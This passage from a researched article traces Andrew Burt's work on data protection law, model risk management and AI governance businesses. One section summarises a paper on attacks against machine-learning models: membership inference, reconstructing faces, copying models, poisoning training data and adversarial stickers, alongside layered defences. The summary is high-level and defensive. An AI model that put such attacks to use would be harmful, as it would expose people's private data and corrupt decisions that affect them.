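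If the bank's model passes the board's test, Burt's answer still works. If it fails, the bank keeps using the customer's data each time it runs the model, and by Burt's reasoning the customer could demand that it stop. This is an inference from the test, since the Irish regulator, which requested the board's opinion, asked about data that was unlawful to use in training, not about withdrawn consent. A company that trains on the basis of legitimate interests faces a different form of the problem, because people have no consent to withdraw but can object to the use of their data.

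### What if the data was unlawful to use from the start?

Burt assumed that the company had permission when it trained the model. If it didn't, the company couldn't rely on the training having been lawful. His article doesn't discuss training without permission, which is what has led the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to make companies destroy models. The FTC enforces American consumer law, so its orders don't show that Burt misread the GDPR, but they matter to any company that trains on American customers' data.

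Gesser, Rubin and Gressel recount that in 2019 the FTC ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to destroy algorithms derived from data it had collected without the necessary notice and consent. In 2021 the FTC took similar action against the photo app Everalbum. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021), Everalbum had to delete the photos of users who had deactivated their accounts, the facial data of users who had not expressly consented, and any facial recognition models developed with users' photos. The law firm Mintz reports that Everalbum had 90 days to delete the models and confirmed in January 2022 that it had done so.

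Later settlements used similar terms, sometimes as a precaution. The FTC's settlement over Kurbo, a weight-loss service that had collected children's data, covered models even though the agency had not alleged that Kurbo trained any, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022). The drugstore chain Rite Aid had to delete photos and videos from its facial recognition system, along with any models "derived in whole or in part therefrom" (quoted in Mintz, 2024).

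Everalbum, Kurbo and Rite Aid settled, and Cambridge Analytica, which had filed for bankruptcy, never answered the FTC's complaint. The cases are therefore weak evidence of what a judge would order against a company that contested the FTC's claims. They do give data provenance a practical use, because a company has to know which of its models were trained on the photos to show that it has deleted all of those models.

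European regulators can also choose their own remedies, but the EDPB reasons differently about what happens to a model after unlawful training. It considers three situations:

- **The same company trains and uses the model, and personal data remains in it.** Regulators decide case by case how far the original breach affects the later use.
- **A different company uses the model, and personal data remains in it.** Regulators should consider whether the new user checked that the model was lawfully built, for example by looking at where the data came from and whether a court had found a breach.
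- **The company that trained the model makes it anonymous before anyone uses it.** If running the model involves no personal data, the original breach should not affect its later operation.

The two approaches can lead to opposite results. Suppose a company trains a model on photos it had no right to use, and nobody can recover anything about the people in the photos from the finished model. Wording like that in the Rite Aid settlement would require the company to delete the model, while under the board's reasoning the company could be punished for the training but still run the model.

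### When is data anonymous?

The board's approach only works if someone can tell when data is anonymous, and Burt had written several articles, some with colleagues, about how hard that is. His IAPP author page lists two guides for lawyers, *Deidentification 101* (on masking and encryption) and *Deidentification 201* (on pseudonymization and anonymization). He called the EU's standard for anonymization unclear in another article and described it as changing in a fourth.

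Pseudonymised data has had names or other identifiers replaced, but someone with the right additional information can still reconnect it to people. Nobody can reasonably do that with anonymous data, so the GDPR doesn't apply to it. The line is hard to draw for the bank's marketing table with the hashed names, because an outsider might have no idea who the customers are, but the bank still has the original table. On an absolute view, the data remains personal as long as anybody can identify the people, while on a relative view it can be personal for the bank and anonymous for the outsider.

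In 2025 the EU's top court, the Court of Justice, chose the relative view in a case about a failed Spanish bank, Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body handling the failure, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors and passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form. Some commenters complained that nobody had told them. According to the court's summary of the ruling, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025), pseudonymised data is not personal data "in all cases and for every person", because a recipient may have no realistic way of identifying anyone.

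The body that collected the comments still had to tell people about the transfer, whether or not Deloitte could identify them, because the judges assessed its duty to inform from its own point of view at the time of collection. The ruling applied the data protection law for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR defines personal data in identical terms.

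The bank's marketing table therefore remains subject to the law even after the names are hashed. The analyst works for the bank, which can still identify the customers, so purpose limitation still applies to the model she trains. If the bank sends the table to an outside agency, the data might be anonymous in the agency's hands, but the bank would still have to tell its customers about the agency. Immuta's masking can lower the risk of misuse inside a company and help the company show that it uses no more data than it needs, but the GDPR still applies.

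The EU is now negotiating whether to change its definition of personal data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that data would not necessarily count as personal just because it could be used to identify someone, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. European regulators objected, and the EU's data protection supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". On 21 October, member states announced their position in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They want to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation. They also want to clarify the legal grounds for training AI on personal data and to allow some training on sensitive data, with new safeguards.

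The European Parliament has not yet agreed on a position. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS, and the Swedish business lobby Svenskt Näringsliv reported in December that a split in the largest party group had paused talks there. Negotiations between the institutions can't start until the Parliament has a position, so companies still have to work with the definition adopted in 2016 and the court's case-by-case reading of it.

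## Why did Burt turn from controlling data to managing the risks of models?

Controlling who may use which data doesn't determine what a model built from that data will do. A bank can train a model on lawful, carefully masked data and still find that it turns down the wrong people or gets worse as customers change. Burt began publishing on these problems in 2018, while he was at Immuta, and launched a law firm to work on them in 2020. He said he started it because law and governance had become a bigger obstacle to AI than the technology.

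### Governing a model nobody can fully explain

A month after the GDPR took effect, Burt, Shirrell and colleagues asked in *Beyond Explainability* (2018) how a firm can govern a technology that its own creators can't fully explain. Stuart Shirrell was a legal engineer at Immuta. The other co-authors were Brenda Leong of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that published the paper with Immuta, and Xiangnong Wang, a Yale law student on an Immuta scholarship.

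They answered that a firm can manage a model's risks without tracing how it reaches each result. The firm can document what the model is for, have other people check it, monitor its inputs and outputs, and prepare to switch it off. They also pointed out that firms often choose how opaque a model is, because a more accurate type may be harder to explain. They wanted data scientists to make that tradeoff deliberately and record their reasons. How much checking a model needs depends on how it can affect people, so more unknown risk is acceptable in a film recommender than in a model used on patients.

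Most work on the risks of machine learning at the time focused on opening the "black box", an approach Burt called "extremely limited" in the description of his talk *Beyond explainability* (2018), given in New York that September. He told Lorica (2018), in *Managing risk in machine learning models*, that the paper's main lesson was that lawyers and data scientists worked separately, with competing aims, and needed a shared process and vocabulary.

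### The three lines of defense

The paper gives five groups of people a part in that process:

- **Data owners** look after the data the model uses.
- **Data scientists** build and maintain the model.
- **Domain experts** know the business problem, such as lending.
- **Validators** check the technical work, and are often data scientists from other projects.
- **Governance personnel** check the legal risk.

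These people form three "lines of defense". In the first line, data owners and data scientists build and test the model and document its aims and assumptions. In the second, validators and lawyers review that work. The third line audits the model at least every six months, and more often if the risk warrants it. The paper is vaguer about who should staff the third line, and it doesn't assign domain experts to any line.

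Validators should also build models on other projects, so that expertise spreads through the firm. But colleagues who take turns checking each other's work have a reason to be lenient.

Much of the checking concerns the model's input data. The first line documents what data the model needs, including any personal information, why that information is there and how the firm protects it. Someone rates the data's quality, including its provenance. Once the model is running, the firm compares incoming data with the training data to detect "data drift", a growing difference between the two. When it finds drift, it alerts both the data owner and the data scientists, and keeps a copy of the alert so that later reviewers can see whether anyone responded.

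The checks on results cover bias, changes over time and feedback loops, in which a model's decisions shape the data it later learns from. A lender that refuses a group of applicants, for example, never learns which of them would have repaid. To test for bias, data scientists change a sensitive detail, such as a person's race, and see whether the result differs. They also look for stand-ins such as postcodes, which can carry much the same information.

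The firm also needs a plan for withdrawing the model. Everyone in the three lines should know how to take it out of use, what would replace it and what the change would disrupt. If the firm withdraws the model, it should promptly explain why to the people who rely on the results.

Two questions on the second line's checklist connect model risk management to data governance. Reviewers must ask whether the right policies covered the data used to create the model, and whether the right policies cover the data it will receive in production. The answers can differ because the production data may come from other people or another source.

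The paper also recommends that firms specify who will use the model's results. It quotes Google researchers who warned that, without access controls, other systems may silently come to depend on a model's output. The marketing team that borrowed the bank's fraud model was one such user. A list of permitted users wouldn't have stopped the team, but a reviewer could have checked the model's actual users against it.

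### One credit model, three reviews

Suppose a bank wants a model to predict which applicants for a personal loan will fall behind on payments.

**The first line** trains the model on 60,000 past loans. The team writes down that the model should reduce losses without refusing more people, and should avoid treating applicants worse because of their ethnicity. A complex model gets 91 percent of test cases right and a simple one gets 90. The team chooses the simple one, records why, and names the loans department as the only permitted user of the scores.

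**The second line** includes a validator from the mortgage team, who rebuilds the model from the documents and gets the same results. She then changes only the postcode on 1,000 test applications, and 80 decisions flip. Census figures show that the postcodes the model penalises have large ethnic minority populations. She sends the model back, and the team retrains it without postcodes.

Meanwhile, a lawyer confirms that the bank may use the old loan records for training, then checks the live data. The income figures in the training data came from application forms, but the live system would take them from applicants' current accounts, which the bank holds for a different purpose. She delays the launch until the live system also uses the forms.

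**The third line** reviews the model six months later. Self-employed people took out 10 percent of the loans in the training data, but they now make up 30 percent of applicants because the bank has started advertising to freelancers. The system sent an alert in the second month, but nobody acted on it. The model predicted that 4 percent of self-employed borrowers would miss a payment in their first three months, and 9 percent did. The reviewers use their authority to withdraw the model, and the bank returns to its old scoring formula while the team retrains.

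The process worked in the second line but partly failed in the third, because the bank had four months' warning and ignored it. If nobody reads the alerts, a review every six months can't make up for it.

### A method borrowed from banking

The paper took much of this from SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on model risk management from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. SR 11-7 stressed "effective challenge", or critical review separate from the model's development. Under the guidance, validators should generally have no stake in whether a model passes. The paper also drew on European banking rules and noted that "three lines of defense" was already a common framework in auditing.

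In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7. Effective challenge, validation and governance generally carry over, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). But the new guidance is looser. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for failing to follow it. Weak practices can still lead to findings of unsafe or unsound banking or of violations of law, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor.

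The new guidance still covers a statistical credit model like the one above, but it leaves out generative AI, which produces text or images, and AI agents. In a separate framework, the OCC (2026) tells examiners how to assess banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence", including agents. The framework starts with defined purposes and permitted uses, and has sections on data governance and on extending model risk management.

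The borrowed method lacks an important check outside banking, because a shop or software company that adopts the three lines mostly supervises itself. A bank that neglects its reviews may have to answer to an examiner.

The paper advises against having senior review boards approve each model individually, as some firms do. It warns that this can hold up production, and recommends that the boards design the review process and audit it afterwards. A board that meets monthly and reviews four models at a time would need more than four years to review 200. Validators and lawyers would still review each model before launch. The advice suits routine models best. For a model that helps decide who gets medical treatment, a firm could reasonably want its executives to approve the launch themselves, and the paper's principle of matching scrutiny to risk would allow for that.

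The recommendations are based on experience with earlier frameworks and credit-scoring practice. The paper reports no test of whether firms that follow them harm fewer people, or whether six-monthly reviews work better than yearly ones. A firm could complete every document and still run a bad model. The authors accepted that no review can certify a model as risk-free, and called the paper a template they hoped others would improve.

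### When the danger is what a model can infer

Seven months later, in the Harvard Business Review article *Privacy and Cybersecurity Are Converging*, Burt (2019) argued more broadly for looking past access to data. Security teams had traditionally worried about intruders. Privacy, he told O'Reilly, had been about whether the party you gave your data to used it as you expected. Burt thought machine learning had given both fields the same main problem, "unintended inferences", meaning facts about people worked out from data that doesn't state them.

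Burt noted that researchers had identified authors from patterns in their writing, estimated the political leanings of areas from the cars visible in Google Street View, and detected neurodegenerative disorders from people's search histories. Such inferences don't require a break-in. Stolen data also becomes more dangerous over time, as new methods extract more from it. Burt concluded that privacy and security teams should work together. He also concluded, as he and Geer had in *Flat Light*, that people should stop expecting consent to protect them.

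The examples show that such inferences are possible, but they don't establish Burt's claim that inference had become the biggest risk. The Street View study was about areas, not individuals. The two large breaches he described, at Marriott and Yahoo, began when intruders accessed records they had no right to see. He also blamed privacy concerns for a $119 billion fall in Facebook's market value, though the Guardian article he linked to attributed the fall to a shock over growth.

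If the harm comes from what a model infers, access control isn't enough, and someone also has to examine the model.

### How models leak data and go wrong

*Warning Signs* (2019), by Sophie Stalla-Bourdillon, Leong, Burt and Patrick Hall, applied this thinking to attacks on models. Stalla-Bourdillon was by then Immuta's senior privacy counsel, and Hall was a data scientist at the machine learning company H2O.ai. They started from the fact that someone can extract private information from a model, or change how it behaves, without getting into the database behind it. They sorted the resulting harms into two kinds.

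**Informational harms** are leaks of training data or of the model itself. An outsider might learn from a model's answers that a particular person was in its training data, which would reveal that person's diagnosis if everyone in the data had the same disease. They might recover some of the data, as researchers did when they reconstructed a recognisable face from a facial recognition model. Or they might copy the model, along with whatever it has retained about people.

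**Behavioral harms** come from manipulating what the model does. Someone may tamper with the training data so that the model makes mistakes that benefit them, such as quoting them a low insurance premium. Or they may give an unaltered model a misleading input. In one experiment, a few stickers on a stop sign made a model misread it.

The paper also described a harm to people who were never in the training data. Other researchers had built a model that detected anxiety and depression in children from their voices. Protecting the recordings used to train it would not protect other children whose voices it could be used to analyze.

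Because no defense is sufficient by itself, they recommended several layers:

- **Protecting the training data.** A firm can add noise to it, for example with differential privacy, at some cost in accuracy. It can also train on data held in separate places, or place intermediate models between the raw data and the one it deploys.
- **Choosing a model people can inspect.** Otherwise an attacker may come to understand it better than its makers do.
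- **Limiting access to results.** The firm controls who may query the model and watches for signs of abuse.
- **Watching and testing.** The firm monitors and documents the model, and asks friendly experts to attack it before anyone else does.

The third layer has a place even in a paper that plays down access to data, because every attack the paper describes, except tampering with the training data, usually requires the attacker to see the model's results. Limiting access reduces the number of possible attackers, and the firm can use a log to spot someone asking unusual questions. The firm can also reveal less in each answer. If a bank's model reports "high" confidence instead of 91.37 percent, both outsiders and the bank's loan officer learn less from it.

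The paper calls access control perhaps one of the "most promising and least examined" protections for data used in machine learning. Two of its four authors worked for a company that sold access controls, but its reasoning is sound regardless. Access control works best for a model used inside a company, because a public chatbot has to answer strangers. The paper concentrates on malicious outsiders, so it says little about employees who misuse a model they are allowed to query.

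*Warning Signs* marks a change of emphasis for Burt. In May 2018 he thought it unlikely that anyone would, in practice, recover personal records from a model. Sixteen months later, he and his co-authors treated leakage as a built-in weakness and wrote that finding out whether someone was in the training data took much less skill than people assumed.

New research can't fully explain the change, because researchers had already published the face reconstruction in 2015 and the copying of commercial models in 2016. Burt's purpose had also changed. In 2018 he was estimating how often the law would make a company retrain, so he could reasonably give rare events little weight, whereas a guide to defenses has to cover rare events if they would do enough damage. Working with Hall, who had already written about attacks on models, may have influenced him too.

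### From white papers to a law firm

Burt taught these ideas before he sold them as legal advice. In March 2019, he and four colleagues from Immuta gave an afternoon tutorial, *Successfully deploy machine learning while managing its risks* (Burt, Touw and colleagues, 2019), for executives and managers at a data conference in San Francisco. Participants worked in teams on data problems and learned how to train, validate and audit models. Two of the five presenters did research on model risk management at Immuta, so the company was already interested in the subject. Burt had wanted to build parts of the Federal Reserve's guidance into its software since about late 2017.

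A year later, he and Hall launched bnh.ai, a law firm focused on AI and analytics. The name stands for "Burt and Hall", according to VentureBeat's *bnh.ai is a new law firm focusing only on AI*. They based the firm in Washington because, Burt said, that was the only place in the country where lawyers and non-lawyers could own a law firm together. That let a data scientist be a co-owner instead of a hired expert.

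Burt has since said the firm began in 2019, but when it officially launched on 19 March 2020, BigDATAwire's *New Law Firm Tackles AI Liability* (2020) reported that it had been running for just over a month. The 2019 date may refer to the planning. Burt stayed at Immuta, which was incubating the firm, and Hall stayed at H2O.ai.

The firm already had a handful of clients at launch, and advised them on fairness, privacy and security. According to *Why this law firm only works on artificial intelligence* (Vanian, 2021), lawyers and data scientists could work together on questions such as how to divide a population when testing for fairness and when to retrain a model. Getting the two professions to talk was part of the job. Hall had told Burt that lawyers feel they have achieved something after discussing a problem, while data scientists feel they have wasted their time if nobody wrote code.

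When Burt announced his new law firm on Immuta's blog, he wrote that his years at Immuta had led him to the "surprising conclusion" that AI's biggest challenges were matters of governance and law. He told BigDATAwire that liability would be the main barrier to adopting AI, and predicted class actions because one faulty model can affect many people. These claims also gave companies a reason to hire his firm.

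Judging by the papers, Burt seems to have come to see data controls as too narrow, but he didn't give that as a reason for starting the firm. The record doesn't suggest that he broke with Immuta, since he kept his job there until about 2022. He seems to have added the risks of models to his work on data, then found that he could build a business around them.

### Turning the advice back into software

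*BNH.AI Experts Seek to Demystify AI Vulnerabilities & Risks in Upcoming CLE* (Murph, 2022) described Leong as a partner in December 2022, when the firm was still called BNH.AI. The firm later became Luminos.Law, and in January 2025 its lawyers and data scientists joined ZwillGen, which specialises in technology and privacy law. Leong, who had become managing partner, took charge of ZwillGen's new AI Division (ZwillGen, 2025).

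By then, Burt had moved on to Luminos.AI, a separate software company. He says it was founded in 2023, while Andrews, in *ZwillGen acquires AI law firm Luminos.Law*, says it split from the law firm in spring 2024. Burt co-founded it with Mike Schiller, apparently the Michael Schiller who helped found Immuta.

The reasons for a separate company were partly financial, because clients had more AI projects than a small law firm could assess by hand, and law firms can't take outside investment. The new company raised $1.7 million in its first round, according to IAPP's *Luminos.AI wants to take on your AI management woes*. Its six early products included a calculator that tests models for bias against legal thresholds. Burt called those thresholds a minimum, to which a firm could add tests from newer research.

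A prototype called Judicial AI went further by turning legal standards into a written "constitution" and using it to train an AI "judge" to check another AI system's output. This resembles Burt's legal engineering at Immuta, but a database rule gives the same answer every time, while an AI judge is itself a model and can be wrong. A firm that relied on one would need to validate and monitor it too.

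Burt is now chief executive of Luminos.AI and a legal adviser at ZwillGen, and the two companies sell products together. In July 2025 they announced automated assessments that include bias tests and, returning to Burt's earlier subject, certifications that data has been de-identified (ZwillGen, 2025). In March 2026, *Introducing the ZwillGen Automated AI Governance Package* (Burt, 2026) presented AI policies, vendor checks and incident plans that ZwillGen's lawyers write and Luminos.AI's software puts into practice. Burt predicted that the package would "fundamentally transform" how companies govern AI, but gave no figures on how often the automated assessments are right.
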